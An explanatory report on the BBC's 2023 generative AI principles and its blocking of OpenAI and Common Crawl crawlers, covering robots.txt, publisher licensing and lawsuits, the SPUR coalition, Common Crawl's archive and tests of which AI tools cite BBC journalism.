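# The BBC's 2023 generative AI principles and its blocking of OpenAI and Common Crawl crawlers

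## What the BBC announced in October 2023 and how a crawler block works

The BBC is the United Kingdom's public service broadcaster, funded mostly by an annual household licence fee. In October 2023 it announced how it intended to use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. It also announced that it had blocked OpenAI and Common Crawl from copying its websites. OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a free archive of the web, from which many AI developers take material.

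The BBC made the announcement in a blog post by Rhodri Talfan Davies, then its Director of Nations, who ran its services in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the English regions. The Hindu's *BBC to explore generative AI in journalism* (2023) reported that the post appeared on a Thursday, which makes the date 5 October. Davies later chaired the BBC's steering group on generative AI and served for a time as interim Director-General, according to Prolific North's *Former BBC Nations chief Rhodri Talfan Davies lands new deputy director-general role* (2026). In June 2026 he became Deputy Director-General, a post that Advanced Television's *Talfan Davies named BBC Deputy Director-General* (2026) described as second-in-command, with responsibility for editorial strategy.

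In the post, Davies presented generative AI as a chance to "deepen and amplify our mission" (quoted in Telangana Today's *BBC implements measures against OpenAI data scraping, embracing generative AI*, 2023), and he expected it to make production and back-office work more efficient. He also raised the risks of misinformation and bias, ethical problems and copyright disputes. Projects in journalism research and production, the archive and personalised services would start within months. ChannelNews' *BBC Blocks Data Scrubbing But Open To AI-Powered Journalism* noted that Davies did not specify what the projects would be.

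Davies wrote that the BBC had already put the block in place. He objected to companies scraping BBC content, or collecting it in bulk by automated means, without permission to train AI models. He wrote that this was not in the public interest and that the BBC wanted "a more structured and sustainable approach" with technology companies. In the passage that The Hindu printed, he referred to crawlers "like those from" OpenAI and Common Crawl, which could include others. He did not name individual crawlers there or describe how the BBC blocked them.

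### The three principles and what the BBC did with them

TVBEurope, a trade magazine for broadcasters, listed the principles: the BBC would always act in the public's best interests, put talent and creativity first, and be open with audiences when AI helped to make content.

The promise about the public's best interests is the broadest and rules out very little. Davies explained it as using the technology to strengthen the BBC's public mission and give audiences more value. He also counted faster back-office work among the benefits, so it is unclear whether a tool that only saves staff time would qualify or whether audiences must notice an improvement. Press accounts of the post mention no measure of public benefit and nobody responsible for judging it. The BBC later partly filled this gap by setting up a steering group of about ten people from different divisions. According to Broadcast,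 a magazine for the British television industry, the group oversees AI across the organisation but does not handle individual cases. "AI representatives" advise programme teams on those.

The clearest guide to what the BBC took the principle to mean is the set of 12 pilot projects it chose in early 2024. TVBEurope described several of them:

- turning live radio commentary on sport into text for the BBC Sport website
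- labelling programmes in more detail, so that staff could find and reuse moments from them
- a "headline helper" that offered journalists a choice of headlines, and a tool that summarised articles
- a chatbot tutor for Bitesize, the BBC's study site for schoolchildren

Most of these rework material that BBC staff had already made, and the BBC went furthest with this kind of use. IBC, which covers the broadcasting industry, reported on the results when the BBC updated its guidance. AI tools had subtitled a handful of programmes on BBC Sounds, the corporation's audio service, accurately enough that the BBC extended the trial to *The Archers* and the *Today* podcast. For English Football League matches, the software transcribed local radio commentaries and picked out goals and red cards, and journalists checked the results before publishing them as live text. Davies concluded that the tools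 often speed up work but do "not remove the need for human oversight given the risk of error".

The principle on talent is less clear. Davies wrote that "no technology can replicate or replace human creativity," which is a claim about what technology can do and leaves open how many subtitlers, translators or writers the BBC will go on employing. The Hindu took it to mean that the BBC would not replace human talent, which is a stronger claim. ChannelNews reported that the principle also covers artists' rights, but didn't explain which ones. An actor may want control over a copy of their voice, while a scriptwriter may want payment when a company trains a model on their scripts, and a broadcaster could honour one claim and ignore the other.

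In practice the BBC has treated AI as an assistant to people who make programmes. "Nothing we're doing at the minute is automation without a human," Peter Archer, its programme director for generative AI, told Flatt (2024), in *Move over, Black Mirror*. Commissioning forms now include a box where producers declare any AI they propose to use, and commissioners discuss it with them. Broadcast gave one rare example of AI use in a finished programme, the BBC2 documentary *The Jennings vs Alzheimer's*, which recreated Carol Jennings's voice after the disease had left her unable to speak.

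Within days of the announcement, DailyAI's *BBC blocks ChatGPT bot, explores Gen AI to create content* (2023) raised the question of whether the BBC would be tacitly approving the mass copying that had allegedly gone into ChatGPT if its staff wrote with the tool. Flatt found that by April 2024, staff in editorial, legal and policy teams were free to try ChatGPT. The BBC was therefore experimenting with the product of a company whose crawler it blocked. These positions are compatible if the BBC objects only to the use of its own content without permission, but they are harder to reconcile with a principle about artists' rights in general.

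The BBC has since defined openness with audiences better than its other principles. Davies promised in 2023 to identify AI-made content publicly and to have people monitor the process. In January 2025 the BBC published guidance for staff and outside producers. Its central rule, quoted by IBC, is that any use of AI in creating, presenting or distributing content "must be transparent and clear to the audience". How to tell the audience depends on the context, and producers may need to explain why they used AI as well as disclose that they did. Broadcast reported that the guidance also covers behind-the-scenes work, such as translating news stories, and gives producers a formula for deciding what to disclose.

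The BBC's labelling practice is narrower than the words "any use" suggest. In *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer says the BBC labels AI where there is a risk that it might "materially" mislead the audience. In news, the BBC also discloses AI that had a significant part in producing an item, even if nobody would mistake the result for something else. Outside news, labelling therefore depends largely on what the BBC considers materially misleading.

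### The rule against writing news with AI

Unlike the 2023 principles, the January 2025 guidance also barred staff from using generative AI to write news stories or do factual research. Rachel Jupp, the BBC's editorial executive for generative AI, told Broadcast that the main editorial aim was to avoid misleading audiences. The tools draw on a wide range of internet sources and sometimes produce false or biased statements, so a journalist who relied on one for facts could repeat its errors under the BBC's name.

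Two months later Archer stated the rule slightly differently, telling Borchardt that generative AI should not be used "directly" for creating news, current affairs or factual content. This version covers more kinds of programme than news stories, but the word "directly" leaves room for some uses, and Archer said he would allow summaries and reformatting.

NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) described Style Assist, a tool the BBC trialled in June 2025. It takes reports from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, a scheme the BBC funds to cover local councils, and rewrites them in the BBC's house style. A senior journalist then reviews the text, and nothing is published without a person's approval. The tool stays within the BBC's rules because the facts come from a human reporter. Even so, a model supplies much of the wording that readers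 see, which might surprise a reader who knew only that the BBC bars AI from writing news.

It is unconfirmed whether the ban still stands in 2026. The safest guide is Archer's statement of March 2025, which is now well over a year old. The BBC has continued to use AI. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares the BBC with Reuters and the Guardian and finds that each uses AI according to its funding and editorial values.

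### Two separate decisions

All of this concerns the BBC's own use of AI, whereas the block concerns other companies' use of BBC content. Davies announced the two together and justified both by appealing to the public interest, and some of the coverage confused them. ChannelNews ended its report by saying that the BBC would not train AI models on news providers' data without consent, but the block is meant to stop other companies from training their models on the BBC's data without its consent.

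An organisation can adopt principles for using AI without blocking crawlers, and vice versa. By October 2023, the Associated Press, the American news agency, had published its own rules for using AI and was also supplying its content to OpenAI for training, as ChannelNews mentioned. A broadcaster could likewise label all its AI-made subtitles and still leave its website open to every crawler.

### Crawling, training and retrieval

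A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents. It usually finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited. Search engines have long depended on crawlers, and AI companies use them for two purposes that are easy to confuse.

The first is training, in which the developer's software builds a model from a large collection of text by adjusting internal numbers until the model predicts the text well. The finished model can run without the original pages. A BBC article in the collection leaves some trace in the model's numbers, mixed with the traces of many other documents, and deleting the article from the BBC's website does not remove that trace.

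Retrieval happens after training, when somebody asks a question. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini fetches relevant web pages and uses them in its reply, so it can report this morning's news even if the developer finished training the model months ago. Retrieval depends on access to the page, or to a stored copy, at around the time of the question.

Davies complained about training, but DailyAI explained the block by pointing out that ChatGPT had just gained live access to the internet, so a user could ask about the day's news without visiting the BBC's site. A block aimed only at training does not address that concern about retrieval. By March 2025 the BBC's stated position had widened. Archer told Borchardt that the BBC was not allowing third parties to scrape its content for inclusion in "AI applications", a phrase broad enough to cover both training and retrieval.

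### How a crawler handles robots.txt

The usual way to refuse a crawler is a plain text file named robots.txt, which sits at the top level of a website and which anyone can read. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, later adopted a formal version. A file that refuses OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, needs only four lines of instructions. This one is an illustration and not a copy of the BBC's own file:

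```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Each pair of lines forms a group. The "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the "Disallow" line gives the part of the site it should stay out of. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) specifies how a crawler should use these groups. GPTBot first requests the robots.txt file and searches it for its own name, ignoring capitalization, which leads it to the first group. It then compares the path of each page it might request with the rule, starting from the first character. Every path begins with a slash, so the single slash in the rule covers the whole site, and GPTBot should request nothing more. A publisher that wanted to block only part of its site would write a longer path, such as "/blog".

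CCBot follows the same steps, finds the second group and stops too. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Common Crawl promises that CCBot will obey these lines and check from time to time whether the site has changed them. Under the standard, a crawler should not normally use a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a publisher that adds or removes a block should see the effect fairly soon.

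The file has no group for any other crawler and no general group, which a publisher would mark with an asterisk, so no rules apply to other crawlers and they may visit everything. Because access is the default, a publisher has to refuse crawlers by name, or use the asterisk and risk turning away the search engines that send it readers.

OpenAI lists several bot names in its current documentation. It treats the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent, so a site can block one and allow the other.

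| Crawler | Why it visits a page | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | To collect material that OpenAI may use in training | Signals that OpenAI should not train its models on the site |
| OAI-SearchBot | To find sites for ChatGPT's search answers | Keeps the site out of those answers, though links to it can still appear |
| ChatGPT-User | To fetch a page after a user's request | Perhaps nothing, since OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply |
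| CCBot | To fill Common Crawl's public archive | Stops CCBot from crawling the site |

The four-line file above therefore does not restrict retrieval by ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI changed its entry for ChatGPT-User, removing the wording under which that agent would comply with robots.txt.

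Even for GPTBot and CCBot, the robots.txt file is only a request. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a web server will still send pages to a crawler that ignores them.

### Why refuse Common Crawl as well

OpenAI was an obvious company for a publisher to block in 2023. Common Crawl sells no chatbot, and it describes its purpose as giving researchers, companies and individuals a free copy of the internet. The reason to block it is that anyone can download its archive in bulk, and AI developers have done so on a large scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA were both trained mostly on data that Common Crawl had gathered (EFF, 2023).

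If the BBC had blocked only GPTBot, CCBot could still have copied BBC articles into Common Crawl's archive, and OpenAI or any other developer could have downloaded the archive and trained on them without sending a crawler to the BBC. Blocking CCBot as well mattered in late 2023 because, according to EFF, only OpenAI and Google had by then told website owners how to opt out. A publisher could hardly write a rule against a crawler whose name had not been published, but by blocking CCBot it could at least keep new copies of its pages out of the archive, whoever might use it.

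A crawler block works only from the day a publisher introduces it. EFF warned that OpenAI and Google would not remove material they already held. Common Crawl samples most websites and seldom archives a whole one, so its earlier collections would hold only some of a site's pages.

Blocking CCBot also has more drawbacks than blocking GPTBot, because it withholds pages from all future users of the archive, whatever their purpose. In *Balancing Discovery and Privacy*, a post that Common Crawl has since marked as obsolete, Xue (2024) warned site owners that the same two lines would withhold their pages from people who use the data to build search indexes, and could make their sites harder to find. Researchers also lose access to the pages through the archive. Common Crawl says people have used its data to improve translation software and track the spread of disease.

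## Why publishers blocked, licensed or sued

Davies defended the block by citing permission, the public interest and a "structured and sustainable approach", and added that the BBC was looking after the interests of licence fee payers. His defence combines claims about consent, payment and public value. A publisher can make one of these claims without the others, and they would call for different remedies.

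If the complaint is about consent, AI companies should ask before they copy, and the BBC should be free to refuse. A free licence would meet that demand. If the complaint is about payment, AI companies should help cover the cost of the journalism they profit from, which a tax on them could achieve even if publishers had no right to refuse. By "sustainable", Davies may have meant payment, but he named no price in the passages the press printed. The claim about public value is the hardest to establish because it depends on whether audiences end up better or worse informed.

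Newspapers can usually treat consent and payment as one demand, since they sell what they publish. The BBC's position is less straightforward because households have already paid for its journalism. This might mean that they should benefit from it through any product they like, including ChatGPT, or equally that a private company should not take what they funded for free. Davies evidently leaned towards the second view. The BBC does not insist that people come to its own website. Its chair, Samir Shah, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that it must also go where people consume content, provided that it gets "attribution and prominence" there. The exchange appears in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), which the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct.

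The BBC's need for money has become more pressing since 2023. Matt Brittin, a former Google executive who became the BBC's Director-General in May 2026, told the same hearing that the BBC had lost £1.3 billion of public funding in ten years and had to save £500 million. He wanted as much commercial revenue as the BBC's remit allows. He also said that the BBC does not own its whole archive, because independent producers hold rights in many programmes. The BBC presumably could not license those programmes to an AI company without their agreement. News has remained outside the independent commissioning system, so it is probably the easiest part of the BBC's output to license.

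### Publishers that blocked before the BBC

OpenAI released GPTBot on 7 August 2023, with instructions for blocking it. Jones (2023) reported in *Major media organizations are putting up "do not enter" signs for ChatGPT* that The New York Times, CNN, Reuters and the Chicago Tribune had blocked it within three weeks. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, a public broadcaster like the BBC, had also blocked it by then, and The Guardian followed at the start of September. All of them were responding to the crawler and could not have been following the BBC, which announced its block in October.

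Jones gave a commercial explanation. Publishers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which depend on visitors, and a chatbot that passes on the news might remove the reason to visit. She also suggested that blocking could put pressure on OpenAI to pay, since it had just agreed to license stories from the Associated Press (AP). Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's standards body IAB Tech Lab, later made a similar point, saying that "without scarcity, marketplaces won't exist". *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes both Katsur and the Telegraph's head of search, who said that publishers block because they get almost nothing in return for access.

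Some publishers also worried about accuracy. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, noted that a brand might fear a chatbot attributing false statements to it. An organisation like the BBC bases its case for public funding partly on trust, so this concern matters more to it than losing advertising does.

### The case for letting crawlers in

OpenAI told website owners in 2023 that access to their sites could help its models "become more accurate and improve their general capabilities and safety". The argument is serious, even though it served OpenAI's interests, because people will ask chatbots about public affairs whether or not publishers approve, and a model that has learned from less reliable reporting may give worse answers. One newspaper's refusal would hardly affect those answers, but refusals by most large newsrooms might. Fletcher found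 that print publications and outlets with a larger reach were more likely to be blocking AI crawlers at the end of 2023, and warned that this could affect the quality of AI answers about news.

Google has defended unlicensed training on different grounds. In January 2026 its policy manager Roxanne Carter told Parliament that a model finds patterns and statistical relationships in text and is "not a database". The news industry publication Press Gazette reported her as saying that, for material freely available on the open web, "we do not believe that we should license". Matthew Sinclair, of the technology trade body CCIA, made a similar case in evidence published by Parliament. He argued that copyright was never meant to restrict learning, whether by people or models. He saw room for licences where a model's output contains protected work, or where a distinctive dataset adds distinctive value.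 The BBC could fairly say that its archive from a century of broadcasting is such a dataset.

Both arguments are relevant to public value and to what the law should allow, but neither is evidence that a publisher has agreed to anything. Carter's account also fits training much better than retrieval, in which an AI assistant takes facts from a report.

### How many publishers block

Fletcher examined archived copies of robots.txt files from throughout 2023 for the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of the year, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI, and half as many blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI was 79% in the United States but only 20% in Mexico and Poland. Like the BBC, 48% of broadcasters blocked OpenAI, compared with 57% of print publications and 31% of outlets that began online.

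No site in the sample that had blocked OpenAI or Google reversed its decision during 2023. Fletcher counted a site as blocking OpenAI if its robots.txt file disallowed GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers. A few sites had blocked all crawlers for years, so not every block counted was a decision about AI.

In January 2026 the digital PR company BuzzStream found that, of almost 100 leading news sites in the UK and US, 79% blocked at least one crawler used for training and 71% blocked at least one used for retrieval. Blocking has clearly spread, but by less than the rise from 48% to 79% suggests. Those two samples cover different countries, and BuzzStream tested crawlers from more companies. Press Gazette's February 2024 count, which Tobitt cited, is a closer comparison. It found that 61 of the 106 biggest UK and US news sites, or 58%, blocked at least one AI crawler.

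The BBC blocked every AI crawler that BuzzStream tested, on both its .co.uk and .com sites. These included OpenAI's search and user-request bots and others from Anthropic, Apple and Perplexity, so by then the BBC was blocking AI retrieval as well as training. The test left out Googlebot, Google's ordinary search crawler. Google-Extended, which was in the test, lets a publisher opt out of Gemini but not of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. To opt out of those, a publisher would have had to block Googlebot and give up its place in Google Search.

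### Why some publishers signed

AP signed with OpenAI in July 2023, before GPTBot existed. By the end of that year Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, had agreed to let ChatGPT use news from its sites to answer questions. The Guardian and the Financial Times later signed with OpenAI too.

A licence pays a publisher for material that a developer may already have copied, and it lets the publisher set conditions on future use. Tobitt (2026) noted in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that many agreements also let publishers build products with the AI company's technology. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, chose to have Amazon pay according to use.

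What publishers sell has also changed. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). There are exceptions, and Keys's *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (2026) reports one that CNN announced in October, in which Google will pay for content to train AI programs and features. But a publisher that considers only training, as Davies did in the announcement, would now miss much of what AI companies pay for.

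Licensing's main weakness is that it leaves most publishers out. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) warned that not all publishers would see a substantial return. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

Even publishers that get an offer may regret taking it. In *The prisoner's dilemma*, Ponsford (2026) asked whether Google's British deals, which bring publishers short-term cash and traffic, would damage the industry's future. The title refers to a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A newspaper that turns Google down loses the money while its rivals take it. If all of them accept, they may help establish a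 product that replaces visits to their own sites.

### Why others went to court

Blocking a crawler stops only future copying, and licensing requires an AI company willing to pay. A publisher that wants compensation for past copying and can't negotiate it has to sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft at the end of 2023. By June 2026 publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against Perplexity, an AI search company that the BBC had threatened with legal action in 2025.

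DPCMO, which represents almost all of Denmark's news industry, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. It alleges that the company trained on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024 and gave publishers no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023. Any publisher whose articles OpenAI collected before it released GPTBot could make a similar complaint. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish content but will not pay for it.

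Lawsuits can also lead to deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled with OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. But a publisher that loses in court could weaken other publishers' bargaining position. The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, in the same month that USA Today's owner filed a new suit against OpenAI.

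Some publishers have started to use contract law as well as copyright. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, described how they are adding "search-only" contracts to their website terms so that they can bill AI companies for unwanted scraping and sue those that don't pay. A contract claim might survive a ruling that training is fair use, but a court would first have to accept that the crawler's owner had agreed to the terms.

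Few large publishers have kept to one course. These examples are not full lists of anyone's deals or lawsuits:

| Publisher | Blocking | Dealings with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Blocked GPTBot by August 2023 | Suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity |
| CNN | Blocked GPTBot by August 2023 | Suing Perplexity; licensing content to Google |
| The Guardian | Blocked GPTBot in September 2023 | Deals with OpenAI and Google |
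| Associated Press | Blocked every AI crawler in the January 2026 test | Licensed stories to OpenAI in July 2023 |
| BBC | Blocked every AI crawler in the January 2026 test | Threatened Perplexity with legal action |

AP's combination of licensing and blocking makes sense for a publisher with stories to sell, because it can deliver them directly to a paying customer while blocking crawlers from companies that have not paid.

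### Copyright law in the UK

The British government proposed a copyright exception that would have let AI companies copy published work unless its owner opted out. A publisher that did nothing would in effect have consented, as is already the case with robots.txt. Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's policy chief, told MPs that weakening the law in this way would be "a huge mistake" (Maher, 2025, *FT policy chief warns MPs watered-down copyright regime for AI*). His position is consistent with the newspaper's licensing of its journalism to OpenAI, because a licence is worth more when the law requires a company to have one.

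In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government backed away from the proposal, leaving it with no preferred option, and made no immediate change to the law. Copying protected work in the UK therefore still generally needed permission, and the exception for computer analysis of texts still covered only non-commercial research. These rules are close to the BBC's position on consent. Their practical effect is less certain, because British copyright law governs copying that happens in Britain, and Sinclair told Parliament that most training takes place in the United States.

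In a similar dispute in Australia, the public broadcasters ABC and SBS want AI companies to pay for news, while Anthropic has asked for an opt-out system. SBS rejected that idea, saying that robots.txt mechanisms "are routinely ignored or bypassed" (Stan, 2026, *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news*).

### From separate deals to SPUR

In February 2026 the BBC founded a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) with the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News. The idea came from Jon Slade, the Financial Times's chief executive, who had called for "a kind of NATO for news" and complained that publishers were each spending enormous sums to keep scrapers out. *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) includes parts of the founders' open letter, which Tim Davie signed as the BBC's Director-General.

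The letter is much more detailed than Davies's 2023 post. It asks for publishers to keep "practical control of their content" and to "receive fair value when it is used". It also warns that people may lose trust in the news if they cannot tell how an AI system reached an answer. The BBC was asking for payment as well as consent, and its "structured" approach had become a plan for shared technical standards and licensing frameworks.

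SPUR does not set prices or negotiate for its members, though it may form a view on how AI companies should pay, for instance each time a crawler takes a page or each time a model uses the content in an answer. Competition law may be one reason, since rivals that agree on prices or refuse customers together risk legal action. Katsur has urged publishers to block AI bots collectively, if only for 72 hours, and joked that a collusion lawsuit would at least mean they were still in business.

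RSL Collective, an American nonprofit, plans to offer AI companies one licence covering all its members, although the plan was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it. DPCMO already bargains for Danish publishers as a single body. Its members include Denmark's public service broadcaster, which shows that a body like the BBC can take part in collective bargaining. So far, DPCMO has interim agreements with search engines, but no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, and the dispute has gone to court.

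In October 2026 SPUR added about 40 members, including The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist, bringing its total to more than 80 in over 20 countries. *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) reported that the new members also included Blog Preston, an independent local site. In November the Daily Mail's owner joined SPUR's board, which already included the BBC and AP (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (CJR, 2026), written by a board member of the Guardian's parent company, asked whether a global alliance should admit publishers such as The Washington Post, whose owner's wealth comes partly from AI.

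The coalition's first standard, also from October, gives AI companies a way to record when they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user, and to send those records to the publisher. Payment by use is impossible without such data, which currently only the AI company often has. *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (Granger, 2026) describes the framework as a request to AI companies, so for now it depends on their cooperation, much as robots.txt does.

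### Whether the BBC has signed a licence

The BBC had announced no AI licensing agreement by the end of November 2026. When SPUR launched, Tobitt singled out the BBC and the Telegraph as founders that had made no such deals, and no BBC deal appears in later public reports. A confidential agreement is possible, but it would be hard to reconcile with the BBC's campaign for transparency.

The BBC signed a deal in January 2026 with YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company. Under the deal, the BBC makes programmes for younger viewers on the platform, and these carry advertisements outside the UK. Dawn's *BBC announces landmark 'partnership' with YouTube* described it as a content partnership and did not mention AI training. Brittin told the Lords committee that he had nothing to do with the deal because it was struck after he left YouTube and before he joined the BBC.

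His arrival nevertheless made a licence seem more likely. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that he had led Google's partnerships with large news publishers. In July he spoke to a Lords committee about working with other European broadcasters on AI and using existing tools in the newsroom. He also saw a chance for the BBC to help build a "sovereign" British model, though only with partners. Lord Tarassenko, an AI researcher on the Lords committee, said that such a model would cost millions to train, compared with trillions for the most advanced ones, and that its makers would control the training data and follow UK law. If the BBC contributed its archive to such a project, it would be allowing AI training on its own terms, which the position Davies set out in 2023 never ruled out.

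## Whether blocking keeps BBC journalism out of AI systems

The BBC's block leaves earlier copies of its pages untouched. Many such copies sit in Common Crawl's archive, where outsiders can look for them.

### Copies made before the block

Alex Reisner searched Common Crawl's archive for an investigation that The Atlantic published in November 2025. By then, several publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. The New York Times did so in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, followed a year later. According to PPC Land, which summarised the investigation, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance in December 2024 that about half of its members' content was gone. Reisner still found large quantities of articles from the Times and the Alliance's members, and he saw no sign in the storage system's logs that anyone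 had altered a content file since 2016.

Common Crawl's public search page was also misleading. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains, including the BBC's, returned the same false result for several crawls. At least one publisher told Reisner that it had concluded from the search page that its articles were gone.

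Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, rejected the accusation of dishonesty the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. Skrenta (2025) wrote that CCBot honours robots.txt and that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from the public search tools. Skrenta called this standard practice in large web archives.

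The reply confirms the main point for the BBC, that its old pages remain in the files. AI developers download those files in bulk, so hiding a page from the search tool does little to keep it from them. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the lawyer's figure of 50%, and Skrenta did not tell Reisner where such figures came from. However, Reisner's evidence concerns pages already in the archive and doesn't show that CCBot kept collecting from the BBC after October 2023.

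Besides editing its robots.txt file, the BBC has sent Common Crawl a legal opt-out request. In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a registry of every such request it had received, so that people who use its data would know which owners had objected (Common Crawl, 2025). *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the BBC is on the registry. The registry only gives notice of an objection, so developers can still train on the BBC's old pages. In April 2026 the American trade body News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to add a warning against unauthorised use, ban AI uses in its terms, and remove articles on request (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*).

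A second American trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Its lawyers told Common Crawl to stop scraping, keeping and sharing its members' protected content, and to remove what it already held. They also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes told publishers it was complying, then said much later that it couldn't because of the cost of solving technical problems. If cost is the obstacle, Common Crawl could delete the content but has chosen not to pay for it, which is a weaker defence than a file format nobody can change. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter when Tobitt asked. Common Crawl has kept publishing, and has analysed a July 2026 crawl on its blog.

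Even a complete deletion would come too late to remove the copies others have already made. Developers have made more than 50 training datasets by filtering Common Crawl's files, according to PPC Land, and people have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times. Google built one of the best known, C4, from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. Any BBC pages in that snapshot that passed Google's filters are now on computers that neither the BBC nor Common Crawl controls.

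### The case for an open archive

Common Crawl's defenders have a good argument that an archive is useful as a historical record partly because the people it records can't alter it. A historian checking how news sites covered an election, for example, would want the pages as they appeared at the time. Skrenta adds that the data supports research on misinformation, linguistics and public health, and Common Crawl counts more than 10,000 research papers that cite it. In Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble defended automated access more generally, because journalists and watchdogs use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws. Noble accepted that AI bots can strain a website badly enough to take it offline.

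A ban on AI uses would also affect research groups as well as large companies. Common Crawl points out that BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, were both trained on its data. Unlike a company with Google's resources, a university group probably cannot crawl the web itself.

But none of this requires Common Crawl to supply commercial developers without conditions. Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit the archive's content, which would help publishers trace where their work was used. Skrenta told Reisner that policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." PPC Land reported that Common Crawl had helped to assemble AI training datasets, which makes the comparison less convincing. It also received $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023,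 though Skrenta says such donations are a small part of its funding and buy no influence.

### What ChatGPT could reach in 2023

Retrieval is easier to observe than training, because an AI assistant usually links to the pages it draws on. In an early test for the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, Marina Adami asked ChatGPT for the latest headlines from leading news sites in five countries. She found that the BBC blocked both GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for users. The Guardian, The New York Times and CNN blocked only GPTBot. The BBC's block therefore covered retrieval by ChatGPT almost from the start, although Davies complained only about training.

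Blocking worked imperfectly. On 3 October 2023, two days before Davies's post, ChatGPT could not open the BBC News front page but linked to other BBC pages, including an explainer about Donald Trump's fraud trial in New York. Minutes later, in a new conversation, it gave no headlines and suggested the BBC's radio bulletin and Ground News, a site that gathers stories from many outlets. The South African site News24 had blocked GPTBot in August, yet ChatGPT was still listing its headlines in mid-October and had stopped reading the site directly by November. Adami warned against drawing general conclusions from such a small test, but it does show that a block may take weeks to have its full effect and that an aggregator can lead an assistant to a story whose publisher has blocked it.

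### IPPR's test of four AI tools

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, ran a larger test in October and November 2025. It put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100. IPPR counted links in the text of an answer and ignored those listed at the bottom, which may not have contributed to it. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that used the BBC, and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) adds the BBC's share of links.

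| Tool | What the BBC could refuse at the time | Answers citing the BBC | BBC share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's search and user-request bots | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | Google-Extended | 0% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | Only Googlebot, and with it Google Search | 52.5% (32 of 61) | 41% |
| Perplexity | Perplexity's crawlers | 36% | 31% |

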